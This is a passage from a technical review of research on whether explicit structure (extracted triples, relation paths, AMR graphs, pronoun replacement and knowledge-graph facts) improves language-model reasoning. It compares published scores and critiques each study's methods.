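- ordinary text for simple lookups

A language model then rewrites the documents in the chosen form. The system splits the question into smaller ones, finds the relevant information for each and combines the results. *Structure-Augmented Reasoning Generation* (2025) points out that choosing the form requires its own trained classifier. Wang and colleagues mention a similar system, SRAG, that extracts tables from several documents and improves answers to questions that draw on all of them.

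*Realize What Matters* (2026) notes that StructRAG converts each document independently. This could easily split one person into two. If one memo refers to "Ana" and another to "Ben's manager", neither conversion has the facts to link them, and any later step has to connect them from the rewritten versions. Restructuring every document also takes many output tokens, and a structure that stops halfway may be worse than none. The paper's re-test of StructRAG raised the output limit from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens to make room for reasoning models.

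*Structure-Augmented Reasoning Generation* proposes a method that requires less computation because the model extracts triples only from relevant passages found by a search system. The method then follows the triples from causes to effects and from effects back to causes, and gives the model the resulting chains. However, the triples can't include facts from passages the search missed.

### Finding the path in a story

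With Structure of Thought, the language model itself has to trace the links it has written down. In *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues (2024) used an ordinary program for this step. In their method, Path-of-Thoughts, a model first extracts triples from a story. The program then finds every path between the two people or objects in the question, and the model answers from each path. For the question about Carl's office, the path would contain the links from Carl to Ben, from Ben to Ana and from Ana to Dina, but not the irrelevant fact that Eve trained Dina.

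The main tests were StepGame, which describes where objects are relative to each other, and CLUTRR, a set of short family stories. In both, the path replaced the original story in the final prompt.

GPT-4o scored 48.7% on ten-step StepGame questions when given the path, compared with 40.0% using chain-of-thought. On CLUTRR, it scored 61.9% with the path and 57.6% with chain-of-thought. But when it received all of its extracted triples instead of the path, it scored only 38.8% on StepGame and 50.7% on CLUTRR, no better than with chain-of-thought. The improvement therefore came from the program, which removed irrelevant links and put the rest in order. Structure of Thought has no such program, so these results are a reason to doubt that extraction explains its gains.

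Zhang and colleagues also passed the paths to a logic solver, a program that applies rules written by human experts. The solver scored 86.3% on the ten-step questions with paths from GPT-4o. The model had evidently extracted most of the necessary links but failed to combine them, much as the models in the Personal Relation Task could write a formula but not follow it. The solver needs a complete set of rules, which is practical for a few directions such as "left" and "above". The researchers did not attempt it for Chinese kinship, which has more than 500 possible terms.

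Extraction accuracy depended on the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo extracted everything correctly from 74.0% of 1,000 test stories with a basic prompt, and from 95.9% with a prompt that had separate sections, a fixed output format and a list of allowed relations. Each story had 20 sentences drawn from a pool of only 100, so real documents would probably be harder. On the family stories, typical errors were missing relations, wrong people and wrong genders.

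Zhang and colleagues describe their method as resilient to such errors, but two details weaken this claim. First, their scoring accepts a set of answers if any of them is right, and a story with several paths can produce several answers. Using only the shortest path would lower the solver's CLUTRR score with GPT-4o from about 68% to 65%. Second, when they deliberately added errors in their tests, they never changed a link on the correct path. The wrong link in the puzzle about Ana, "Dina -> manages -> Ben", replaces a link on the correct path, so the tests don't cover that kind of mistake.

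### Reasoning models

A model trained to reason may already work out the relevant links before it answers, without a special prompt. The later experiments by Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence on this, because they include GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort. The table shows scores on ten-step StepGame questions and on CLUTRR, with the language model and not the solver giving the final answer:

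| Model | StepGame, direct | StepGame, chain-of-thought | StepGame, path | CLUTRR, direct | CLUTRR, chain-of-thought | CLUTRR, path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.1% | 31.6% | 41.8% | 24.2% | 52.8% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o | 37.7% | 40.0% | 48.7% | 45.5% | 57.6% | 61.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.8% | 44.5% | 57.2% | 47.9% | 57.4% | 67.7% |
| o1-mini | 42.0% | 37.5% | 49.3% | 58.4% | 61.0% | 58.5% |
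| GPT-5, minimal effort | 27.5% | 60.5% | 68.9% | 28.6% | 55.2% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 81.4% | 82.0% | 83.7% | 73.2% | 70.2% | 71.5% |

At medium effort, GPT-5 gained only 2.3 points from the path on StepGame and lost 1.7 on CLUTRR. At minimal effort, the path more than doubled both scores, though chain-of-thought alone accounted for most of the improvement. Since the model and the questions were the same, this is fairly strong evidence that built-in reasoning makes the extra steps unnecessary on such tasks. GPT-5's own method worked about as well as the path, but the results don't show that it internally lists the links. Scores on CLUTRR may also have had little room to improve, because Zhang and colleagues found wrong or incomplete answers in the datasets' answer keys.

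The other two models that the paper classifies as reasoning models followed this pattern less closely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained at least ten points over chain-of-thought on both StepGame and CLUTRR, while o1-mini gained only on StepGame. Both models may have had less room to reason than GPT-5, because their output was limited to 4,096 tokens while GPT-5 kept its default limit.

Extraction could still save reasoning tokens. With the path, GPT-5 at minimal effort came within about 8 points of its medium-effort direct score on CLUTRR and 13 on StepGame. When the solver gave the final answer, accuracy on StepGame was 87.8% at both minimal and medium effort.

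## Adding a formal representation of each sentence's meaning

When a model extracts a structure itself, any benefit of the structure is hard to separate from the effects of the extra writing and extraction errors. Researchers can avoid this by using a separate program, called a parser, to turn each sentence into a graph before the model sees it. The most popular format is Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which records who does what to whom. The parser works only from the sentence, so its graph contains no outside facts. This makes AMR a fairly direct test of whether making relations explicit helps the model.

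### A sentence as a graph

Banarescu, Bonial and colleagues (2013), in *Abstract Meaning Representation for Sembanking*, introduced the format with the sentence "The boy wants to go". Written out as text, or linearised, its graph looks like this:

```
(w / want-01
   :arg0 (b / boy)
   :arg1 (g / go-01
            :arg0 b))
```

The letters w, b and g name the nodes. "want-01" is one sense of "want" in PropBank, a catalogue of verb senses. Its arg0 is whoever does the wanting, and its arg1 is what they want. The last line reuses b to show that the boy is also the one who goes, which a reader of the English sentence has to infer.

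AMR treats pronouns the same way. In "The boy lost his toy", an example from *Coreference* in the AMR annotation guidance, the boy's node also represents the toy's owner. For "Ana told Dina that she would manage Ben", a parser would have to reuse either Ana's node or Dina's for "she", so the graph, like a triple, would not show the ambiguity.

The format also omits tense and articles, and it gives "go" the same status as "want" although the boy may never go. It also handles "every" badly. *Separating Argument Structure from Logical Structure in AMR* (2019) points out that the graph for "every snake bit itself" literally means that every snake bit every snake. The main experiments with language models kept the original sentence in the prompt, so the models still had whatever information the graph omitted.

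### AMR in prompts for GPT-4

AMR helped earlier language systems that researchers had trained to use it. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Role of Semantic Representations*, asked whether it also helps a model without further training. They compared AMR to numerals, because "388 + 12" is easier to work with than the same sum in words. But the best format in theory may not be the best for a particular model, because a model can only use what its training has prepared it for.

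They added the graphs to prompts for five tasks and told the models that they could refer to them. These are the results for the June 2023 version of GPT-4:

| Task | Score with text only | Change with AMR | Examples helped | Examples hurt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting paraphrases | 78.3 | −3.0 | 16.5% | 20.2% |
| Translating into German | 27.5 | −0.8 | 16.5% | 21.2% |
| Identifying logical fallacies | 55.6 | −0.5 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
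| Extracting events from biology papers | 39.7 | −3.9 | 4.8% | 11.7% |
| Writing database queries | 43.8 | +0.6 | 4.9% | 4.3% |

AMR also lowered most scores for GPT-3.5 and three older OpenAI models. The averages changed little, but more than a third of GPT-4's paraphrase answers got better or worse. Researchers could use AMR only for the sentences that benefit if they could identify them in advance, but the best classifier that Jin and colleagues trained for this had an F1 score of 34%, compared with 16% for random guessing. Many of the changes may therefore be noise.

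Idioms were one clear source of errors. The graph for "Her swan song disappointed her fans" contains a song and a swan, so it resembles the graph for "bird song" more than the one for "final performance". On two sets of paraphrases with slang, AMR lowered GPT-4's scores by 6.6 and 8.8 points. Results also tended to be worse for sentences with many named entities, but this correlation was very weak (−0.06).

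GPT-4 also had trouble drawing the right conclusion from the graphs. On 50 paraphrase questions that the researchers checked by hand, it listed the similarities and differences between two graphs with an F1 score of 97%, but its final answer agreed with that list only 80% of the time. GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake in the puzzle about dancers who swap partners.

### The case for fine-tuning

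In *SR-LLM*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) replied that the problem was the notation. Models see little AMR in training, so the team tried two ways of making it more familiar. They also tested syntax trees and first-order logic formulas, and most of their published scores are averages over the three formats.

The simpler method rewords the graph as plain sentences. Fixed templates turn each link into a statement such as "person is the doer of the action", and GPT-4o mini then polishes the result. Adding the original notation lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on all ten tasks, while adding the reworded version raised it on all ten. The reworded version also raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on eight of the tasks, but GPT-4o mini's on only four.

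This fits the idea that weaker models need more help with relations, but Llama may also have benefited from receiving stronger models' interpretations of each sentence, whatever their form. GPT-4o had produced many of the structures, and GPT-4o mini was given the original sentence while polishing.

The other method is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of a task. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on all ten tasks together, adding a structure to half of the examples. On PAWS, a test of detecting paraphrases, this model scored 81.0 with structures in the prompt, compared with 68.9 for a version trained only on text. On SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the scores were 54.9 and 35.5.

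### The reproduction

In *On the (In)effectiveness of AMR Augmentation for Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Staiano and Sullivan tried to reproduce these gains in September 2026. They used Llama 3.1 8B again and added Qwen3-8B. They had to leave out one of the ten tasks because its training data was not public, and guess some settings because the original code was not public either. They chose the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes a model, separately for the versions with and without AMR, and trained each version five times.

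The table compares the two studies' scores for Llama after training on all the tasks together. The original scores with structure are averages over the three formats.

| Task | Original, text only | Original, with structure | Reproduction, text only | Reproduction, with AMR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 35.5 | 54.9 | 90.9 | 91.3 |
| Paraphrases (PAWS) | 68.9 | 81.0 | 93.1 | 92.6 |
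| Sentiment (SST-2) | 75.6 | 83.7 | 96.2 | 96.5 |
| Word senses (WiC) | 67.0 | 74.7 | 76.7 | 75.4 |
| News topics (AGNews) | 76.5 | 82.6 | 91.2 | 90.4 |
| Database queries (SPIDER) | 41.2 | 48.9 | 57.1 | 58.3 |
| Named entities (CoNLL2003) | 75.8 | 76.7 | 92.3 | 93.8 |
| Biology events (PubMed45) | 78.9 | 81.9 | 72.1 | 71.7 |
| Translation (WMT16) | 29.1 | 30.3 | 29.0 | 29.2 |

The largest gains in the original experiment were measured against a weak baseline. The text-only model scored 35.5 on SNLI, which is close to guessing among the three possible answers, even though it had trained on the task. BERT, a much smaller model from 2018, gets about 91%. In the reproduction, the text-only model scored higher on seven of the nine tasks than the original model did with structure. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the original experiment was probably set up wrongly. A weak baseline doesn't explain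 every gain, because the original text-only scores on PubMed45 and translation were not low, and adding structure improved them by 3.0 and 1.2 points.

The team also trained the models on each task separately, which makes 36 comparisons (nine tasks, two models and two ways of training). Only two showed a significant difference. AMR helped Llama write database queries but made Qwen worse at SNLI. At a 5% significance threshold, about two of the 36 comparisons would show a difference by chance even if AMR had no effect.

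To check whether the models had failed to learn the notation, the researchers first trained them to turn AMR graphs back into sentences. Llama scored 46.0 on this, close to the 47.4 of the best specialised system, so it could evidently read the graphs, but it still did no better on the tasks. This is strong evidence that unfamiliar notation was not the main obstacle.

Text-only scores were already above 90 on several of the nine tasks, leaving little room for improvement, so the researchers added four tasks with longer texts: finding the participants in an event, summarising news articles, judging entailment from a passage and answering logic questions. They placed each sentence's graph directly after the sentence. The versions with AMR scored higher in only three of 16 comparisons and lower in ten, and no difference exceeded two points.

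### Testing whether the graph adds anything

A graph could fail to help because the model can't use its relations or because the model has already worked them out from the sentence. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The test had three steps:

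1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the relations in 178 AMR graphs in plain English, with sentences such as "It was the 30th season of the league."
2. The researchers measured how well Llama and Qwen predicted each description from the original sentence, with and without its AMR graph.
3. They repeated the measurement with only the labels of the graph's nodes, such as "season", "league" and "30", and none of the relations between them.

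If the models were learning relations from the graph, the full graph should help much more than the list of labels. These are the perplexities for the models without fine-tuning:

| Model | Sentence only | Sentence and AMR | Sentence and node labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.42 | 3.64 | 3.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.11 | 14.91 | 14.34 |

The labels alone produced about 90% of the improvement for Llama, and they helped Qwen more than the full graph did. In six fine-tuned versions of the models, the labels accounted for between 79% and 100% of the improvement. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that anything resembling formal logic leads a model to predict short, plain statements. A simpler explanation is that the descriptions reuse the graph's words, so listing those words makes the descriptions easier to predict. The relations added little, apparently because the models had already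 inferred them from the sentence.

Relations from outside the text may be more useful. Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez (2026), in *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference*, took word relations such as "dog is a type of mammal" from ConceptNet, a public network of everyday concepts. Their method improved some models' accuracy at judging entailment by about 10%. It also combined answers from several prompts, so the added relations may not account for all of the improvement.

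### Larger models and parser errors

The main experiments in the reproduction used models with 8 billion parameters. Nguyen and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 70B, but only once per condition, and AMR did better in half of the 18 comparisons. They tested no formats other than AMR, so another format might work better. None of these studies tested a leading model from 2026. However, the reworded structures helped GPT-4o mini less than Llama 3.1 8B, which gives little reason to expect larger gains from stronger models.

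Parser errors could also hide a benefit. Yuen, Chan and Mishra (2026), in *Putting Meaning Back in Abstract Meaning Representation*, show that even good parsers sometimes get a sentence's central relation wrong. In one graph, the parser marked the teacher as the person who left, when it was the student. One such error barely lowers a parser's score, because the usual measure counts how many links match a human-made graph. Yuen and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for errors in the output of AMRBart, a strong parser. GPT-4o made repairs to about 6% of graphs for ordinary text and 31% for deliberately difficult sentences.

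The evidence on how much such errors matter is mixed. Jin and colleagues compared human-made graphs with a parser's on 131 sentences and found no significant difference in how well GPT-4 identified named entities. Zhang and colleagues selected 70 flawed graphs for each of five tasks and corrected them. Across three models, the flawed graphs lowered scores in every comparison, and the corrected graphs raised every score when reworded as sentences. Many of these gains were small enough to come from one or two examples. The losses were often larger, so a wrong graph may hurt more than a correct one helps.

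### Replacing pronouns before answering

Explicit relations should help most when a text is hard to interpret, for example because it has many pronouns. AMR is of limited use here because each graph covers one sentence. *AMR Beyond the Sentence* (2018) gives the example "Bill left for Paris. He arrived at noon", where the second graph identifies the person only as "he" unless an annotator adds a link to Bill. The reproduction's tests on longer texts used a separate graph for each sentence, so we can learn little from them about such links.

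A more direct approach is to replace each pronoun with a name before the model reads the text. *Bridging Context Gaps* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) does this for long documents. The system divides a document into overlapping parts, and a specialised model decides which expressions in each part refer to the same thing. The system then scores each pair of expressions by how often the model matched them, as a share of the parts that contain both. If no part contains both, the system looks for a third expression that links them and multiplies its scores with each. For instance, if "Ana" and "the manager" score 0.95, and "the manager" and "she" score 0.96, then "Ana" and "she" score 0.91. This is above the threshold of 0.9, so the system treats them as the same person and replaces both with the most frequent expression for that person that isn't a pronoun.

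Liu and colleagues report a 3.61% improvement for GPT-4o on tests with long texts. The method replaces both pronouns and descriptions such as "the manager" with a name, so part of the gain may come from using one name consistently.

Jang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accuracy*, had GPT-4o mini rewrite shorter passages and gave them to seven small models. The table shows how many points each model gained on yes/no questions (BoolQ), multiple-choice questions (Belebele) and questions that require a short written answer (SQuAD):

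| Model | BoolQ | Belebele | SQuAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.1 | +2.7 | +4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | +3.0 | +22.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.0 | +7.8 | +25.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0 | +4.0 | +40.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.1 | +4.3 | +10.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.1 | +0.6 | +7.8 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.3 | +0.1 | +3.2 |

The gains on SQuAD are too large to credibly come from removing pronouns. The rewriting removed an average of only one pronoun per SQuAD passage, slightly fewer than on BoolQ, where scores hardly changed. SQuAD's scoring compares the words of an answer with those of the expected answer, so a change in the length of the models' answers could have had a large effect on the scores. The paper also gives two scores for Mistral with the same rewritten passages, 44.0 in one table and 74.0 in another.

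Jang and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit more. This holds for Qwen and Gemma on Belebele, but on SQuAD the larger Llama and Qwen models gained far more than the smaller ones. The modest gain on Belebele is the most plausible benefit.

Neither study separated pronouns whose referent is clear from those that the text leaves ambiguous. The prompt for GPT-4o mini told it to replace every ambiguous pronoun and gave it no way to say that it couldn't tell who was meant. Models may not notice the difference on their own. *Correct-Detect* (2025) describes a test in which people and models could either say whom "he" or "she" referred to or call the pronoun ambiguous. People agreed much less on the ambiguous sentences than on the clear ones, but GPT-4o's consistency fell only from 43.5% to 40.4%, and Llama 3.1's from 25.7% to 23.6%. A model may therefore rewrite "she" as "Ana" whether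 or not the text supports it.

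## Placing knowledge graph facts in the prompt

Triples from a knowledge graph can make relations explicit and also add information, such as a staff list. By contrast, a program that replaces "she" with "Ana" may be guessing.

### From a question to ten triples

The simplest way to use a knowledge graph takes four steps. Suppose a user asks "Who manages Ben?"

1. A program finds the names in the question and matches each one to a node in the graph, a step called entity linking.
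2. It fetches every triple that contains the node for Ben.
3. It ranks these triples by how similar they are in meaning to the question, as judged by a small model made for comparing sentences.
4. It writes the best ones into the prompt, above the question.

*Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (Baek, Aji and Saffari, 2023) tested a version of this method that uses the ten best triples. When the researchers asked GPT-3 where the musician Alex Chilton died, it invented a car accident in 1979. With triples from Wikidata in the prompt, it correctly answered New Orleans. When the researchers changed the place in the triple to Los Angeles, GPT-3 answered Los Angeles.

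Every step can fail. The program may link the question to the wrong Ben. Fetching only the triples that contain Ben leaves out (Dina, trained, Ana), which a model needs to answer "Who trained Ben's manager?" On Mintaka, a set of fairly complex questions, the triples one step from the entities contained an answer only 40% of the time, even when people had marked the right entities. With an automatic linker, this fell to 22%. Including triples two steps from the human-marked entities raised the share from 40% to 62%, but brought in many more irrelevant triples. The ten best-ranked triples then contained an answer for 27% of questions, barely more than the 25% with one step.

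The researchers tested 11 models that are now very old, and compared the ranked triples with ten random triples about the same entities. These are some of the scores with Wikidata, on Mintaka and on the simpler questions of WebQSP:

| Model | WebQSP, no triples | WebQSP, random | WebQSP, ranked | Mintaka, no triples | Mintaka, random | Mintaka, ranked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
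| T5 (0.8 billion parameters) | 10.3% | 17.9% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 17.6% | 19.7% |
| T0 (11 billion) | 44.2% | 47.7% | 58.7% | 23.7% | 26.2% | 29.5% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 67.6% | 60.6% | 69.6% | 56.3% | 51.6% | 56.9% |
| Average of all 11 | 32.9% | 38.3% | 50.7% | 26.2% | 28.2% | 32.3% |

The largest model gained almost nothing here, and random triples made it worse. It gained ten points on WebQSP, though, when given triples from Freebase, the graph the questions were designed for. Random triples helped the smaller models partly because they happened to contain an answer for 23% of the WebQSP questions.

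Baek and colleagues also had each model write down relevant facts from memory before answering. Adding facts from an outside source had helped these models, but this lowered the average WebQSP score from 32.9% to 26.4%, probably because many of the recalled facts were wrong.

### Triples against prose

Dai, Hua and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought* that triples worked better than sentences conveying the same information, even when the triples were in random order. They took triples from Wikidata and converted them to prose, either with fixed rules or with a text-generating model. ChatGPT and two sizes of Vicuna, an open model, generally scored highest with the unordered triples and lowest with the most fluent text.

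A model that writes fluent text can drop or distort facts, so the researchers ran a second test with documents that people had written and other people had annotated with triples. The models received either the document or its triples. These are the results for documents from Wikipedia:

| Model | One hop, text | One hop, triples | Two hops, text | Two hops, triples | Three hops, text | Three hops, triples |
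| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 59.2% | 75.5% | 19.4% | 23.0% | 17.7% | 25.3% |
| ChatGPT | 55.3% | 73.4% | 14.3% | 19.9% | 14.0% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3 | 50.2% | 74.0% | 18.6% | 21.8% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| Vicuna 13B | 47.6% | 73.3% | 15.4% | 16.4% | 13.9% | 14.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | 34.9% | 50.1% | 9.5% | 11.0% | 8.6% | 10.5% |

Triples also did best in every comparison on abstracts of biomedical papers, but the inputs weren't matched for content. The researchers built the questions from the triples, so the triples contained exactly the relations that the questions were about, while the documents contained a lot of other text. It would have been fairer to compare the triples with one plain sentence per triple. The first test included something close to this, sentences written by fixed rules, and these also did worse than triples.

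Triples added 15 to 26 points on one-hop questions, where the model only has to find a fact, but at most 8 points on questions that require joining facts. The gains therefore seem to come more from having less text to search than from better reasoning about relations. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025) similarly reports that triples suited GPT-3.5 best on simple one-hop questions. It also describes a commonsense question that GPT-3.5 answered correctly from sentences but incorrectly from triples.

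Rewording a triple can change whether a language model judges it true. *OMNIA* (2026) describes a system that asks a model to judge candidate triples. The model changed its verdict on one triple to "true" when the prompt expressed it as the sentence "A member of the Theophrastaceae is a pistachio tree". Sentences worked poorly on the dataset this triple came from, apparently because the dataset's entities have labels such as "X.nn.02", which make little sense in a sentence.

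Triples can be written in several notations. *KG-LLM-Bench* (Markowitz, Galiya and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models from 2024 the same graphs of 200 triples in five notations. JSON grouped by subject had the highest average score (42%), and a plain list of triples was close behind. RDF Turtle and JSON-LD, the two notations designed for linked data on the web, scored 35% and 34% and took about three and five times as many tokens as the plain list. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with Turtle and Amazon's Nova Pro did best with JSON-LD. The study did not test a prose version.

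### Wrong and missing triples

Real graphs contain errors and gaps. Dai and colleagues imitated these by replacing or deleting between 10% and 90% of the entities in the triples. They conclude that larger models are more easily harmed. On LC-QuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikidata, deleting 90% of the entities lowered ChatGPT's score by 31 points and Vicuna 7B's by only 20.

However, ChatGPT also started much higher, at 50.6% compared with 32.8%. On the two large question sets, both models lost between 60% and 65% of their original scores at the highest level of damage. Vicuna 13B lost slightly less, between 54% and 59%. The results show that more accurate models lose more points when the triples are bad, but they do not show that size makes a model fragile.

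The researchers also conclude that wrong entities do more harm than missing ones, but at 90% damage the difference was at most about 1.5 points on the two large question sets. It was larger on the third set, but that set had only 64 questions.

### Python, JSON and fine-tuning

Another approach is to train a model on facts written in a structured form, so that it gets better at joining them. Wu and Tsioutsiouliklis (2024), in *Thinking with Knowledge Graphs*, compared prose, JSON and Python for this purpose, using Llama 3.1 8B. For "Who trained Ben's manager?", the Python form would look like this:

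```
facts = {
    "manager": {"Ben": "Ana"},
    "trained by": {"Ana": "Dina"}
}
manager = facts["manager"]["Ben"]
answer = facts["trained by"][manager]
```

The JSON form contains only the facts, as in the first four lines. The Python form adds the two steps that lead to the answer, and the prose form also states the conclusion ("The person who trained Ben's manager is Dina"). So the JSON form differs from the other two in syntax and also leaves out the reasoning. A second Python form replaces the two steps with a reusable function that can follow any number of relations.

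In the main tests, the prompt contained no facts about the question, so the model had to recall them. Without training or an example, it correctly answered 16.3% of the two-step questions in the first dataset. One worked example in the reusable Python form raised this to 19.1%, but an example in JSON lowered it to 7.8%. The examples put the answer before the code, so the model couldn't use its code to work out the answer.

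The researchers emphasise a much larger gain from the Python example, from 38.2% to 67.9%. These percentages cover only questions for which the model got both individual facts right. There were fewer such questions with the example (1,113) than without it (1,593), so the two percentages are based on different sets of questions.

Fine-tuning had a larger effect. The table also shows what happened when the prompt did supply the necessary information, as the two separate facts for dataset 1 and as passages of text for dataset 2:

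| Form used in fine-tuning | Dataset 1, from memory | Dataset 1, facts supplied | Dataset 2, from memory | Dataset 2, passages supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 16.3% | 88.6% | 1.9% | 10.9% |
| Prose | 25.6% | 87.9% | 11.0% | 44.7% |
| JSON | 20.8% | 92.3% | 10.0% | 46.6% |
| Python, separate steps | 26.2% | 87.2% | 12.1% | 52.8% |
| Python, reusable function | 26.5% | 96.4% | 12.3% | 59.2% |

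The best accuracy from memory fell from 26.5% on the first dataset to 12.3% on the second. The original model's score fell just as far, and fine-tuning added about ten points on both datasets. Each dataset also had its own training questions, so the drop isn't evidence that the training failed to transfer. The choice between Python and prose accounted for only about one of the ten points.

Supplying the two facts made far more difference than any training. It raised the original model's accuracy on dataset 1 from 16.3% to 88.6%. Given the same facts, Llama 3.1 70B reached 96.1% without fine-tuning, roughly matching the best fine-tuned small model.

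Python had a clearer advantage with passages, where the reusable form scored 14.5 points above prose. But Llama's 10.9% before fine-tuning is suspiciously low. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, scored 46.9 on questions from the same source in the Structure of Thought experiments, though the scoring may have been different. Fine-tuning may have helped partly by teaching Llama what form of answer the test expected.

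Training only on questions with one or two steps partly generalised to three-step questions. Accuracy on these rose from 20.4% to 38.0% with the reusable Python form and to 31.0% with prose.

### Facts the model already knows

A graph can only add information that the model lacks. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) tested this with medical questions in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*. Both are affiliated with Samyama, which develops the graph engine they used, although their main result on public data does little to promote it.

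One study tested four OpenAI models on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The facts added to the prompt came from PrimeKG, a public graph of drugs, diseases, symptoms and genes. One method searched for nodes related to the question and put their neighbouring triples in the prompt. In the other method, GPT-4.1 acted as an agent that wrote queries in Cypher, a language for searching graphs, and could correct a failed query up to twice. The model being tested then received the results.

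For the second part of the study, the researchers generated a graph of fictional drugs and diseases, whose facts no model could have learned in training. They then asked four-option multiple-choice questions about the graph.

| Model | MedQA, alone | MedQA, nearby triples | MedQA, agent | Invented facts, alone | Invented facts, agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.3% | 69.3% | 72.7% | 23.3% | 98.7% |
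| GPT-4o mini | 82.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% | 22.0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 23.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 21.3% | 100% |

Adding knowledge graph facts to the prompt changed accuracy on MedQA by at most 3.4 points, which is within the margin of error. On questions about invented facts, it raised every model from guessing to near-perfect accuracy. Small tests of this method can easily mislead. In a pilot with eight questions, the graph seemed to help weak models by 25 points and hurt strong ones by 12.5, but the pattern disappeared with 200 questions.

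The researchers then put both textbook and invented facts in one graph. On 24 textbook facts about which drug treats which disease, all four models scored 100% with or without the graph. On 80 invented facts, they scored between 22.5% and 32.5% without the graph and 100% with it. A program that looked up the answers without a language model also scored 100% on both kinds, so these questions required finding a fact but no further reasoning.

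Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that public graph facts are redundant because the models have already learned them. This is plausible for GPT-5.2, which had few errors left to correct. It is a weaker explanation for GPT-4.1 nano, which got almost 29% of the MedQA questions wrong and still did not improve significantly. The graph may have lacked the facts the model needed, or the searches may have missed them. The agent's reported success rate of 82% includes every query that returned a result, even an irrelevant one. Many exam questions also describe a patient and require a diagnosis, so some errors may have come from poor reasoning rather than missing facts.

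### The same facts as plain text

A separate test in the clinical study compared the graph with ordinary text. The researchers wrote 40 more invented facts into source passages and asked two questions about each fact. The model scored 20% without the passages and 100% with the relevant passage in the prompt. The system also scored 100% when an agent first extracted each fact into a graph.

This suggests that the gain came from the information rather than the graph form. Both scores were perfect, so one form might still have an advantage on harder questions. The test also gave the model the right passage, which a real system would have to find.

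The test needed 40 calls to a language model with the graph and 80 with the text. The graph needed fewer because a model extracted each fact only once, and a program answered the second question about it without a model. The graph also recorded where each fact came from.

### New drugs with familiar names

A model can sometimes correctly answer a question about a fact newer than its training data. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru asked models which drug treats a given condition, using 13 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2026, after most of the models had finished training. Without the knowledge graph, the models got about 84% right.

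The researchers attribute this to the drugs' names, which often follow conventions. A name ending in "-penem" indicates an antibiotic, and one ending in "-trelvir" an antiviral. The clear exception was pivekimab sunirine, whose name does not indicate the rare blood cancer it treats. The models identified it in only one of 12 attempts, but both ways of using the graph gave the right answer.

Names can't be the whole explanation, because the models also did well on some drugs with uninformative names. For example, they matched tividenofusp alfa to Hunter syndrome, a rare inherited disease, about 83% of the time. Drugs usually spend years in trials before approval, so the training data may have included text about them. Under either explanation, the date of a fact is a poor guide to whether a model needs it in the prompt. Developers can check by first asking the model the question without the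 graph.

Replacing real names with invented ones is a more reliable way to prevent a model from answering from memory. Markowitz and colleagues did this in their comparison of notations, and it changed the overall results by only 0.2%. But their questions were about the contents of a sample from a larger graph, such as how many relations of one type a country had in that sample. Knowledge of the real country would have been little help even if the model had seen its name.

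### When a triple contradicts what the model learned

Suppose a model learned in training that Ana manages Ben, and the prompt contains the triple (Dina, manages, Ben). The model should follow the triple if Dina took over last week and rely on what it learned in training if the triple is a mistake, but it usually can't distinguish the two cases.

Dell’Oro, in *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, a master's thesis from 2026, measured how often models follow such triples. The test used 1,462 WebQSP questions and replaced the correct answers throughout the graph with slightly different, very different or absurd ones, or with meaningless strings of eight characters. Two existing systems, Graph Constrained Reasoning (GCR) and Reasoning on Graphs (RoG), found paths through the graph, and GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 nano answered from them. The table shows how often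 the answer matched the graph when the model had known the right answer without it and the system had found a suitable path:

| Answer in the graph | GPT-4.1 nano, GCR | GPT-4.1 nano, RoG | GPT-4.1, GCR | GPT-4.1, RoG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 95% | 93% | 98% | 98% |
| Slightly different | 72% | 57% | 72% | 53% |
| Very different | 59% | 46% | 76% | 49% |
| Absurd | 69% | 50% | 73% | 51% |
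| Meaningless string | 28% | 8% | 50% | 16% |

The models followed the altered graph about half to three quarters of the time when the new answer was a name, date or number. They answered with a meaningless string much less often, which is reasonable because such a string looks more like a data error than a real answer. GPT-4.1 answered only 86 questions, so its results are much less certain than those for nano.

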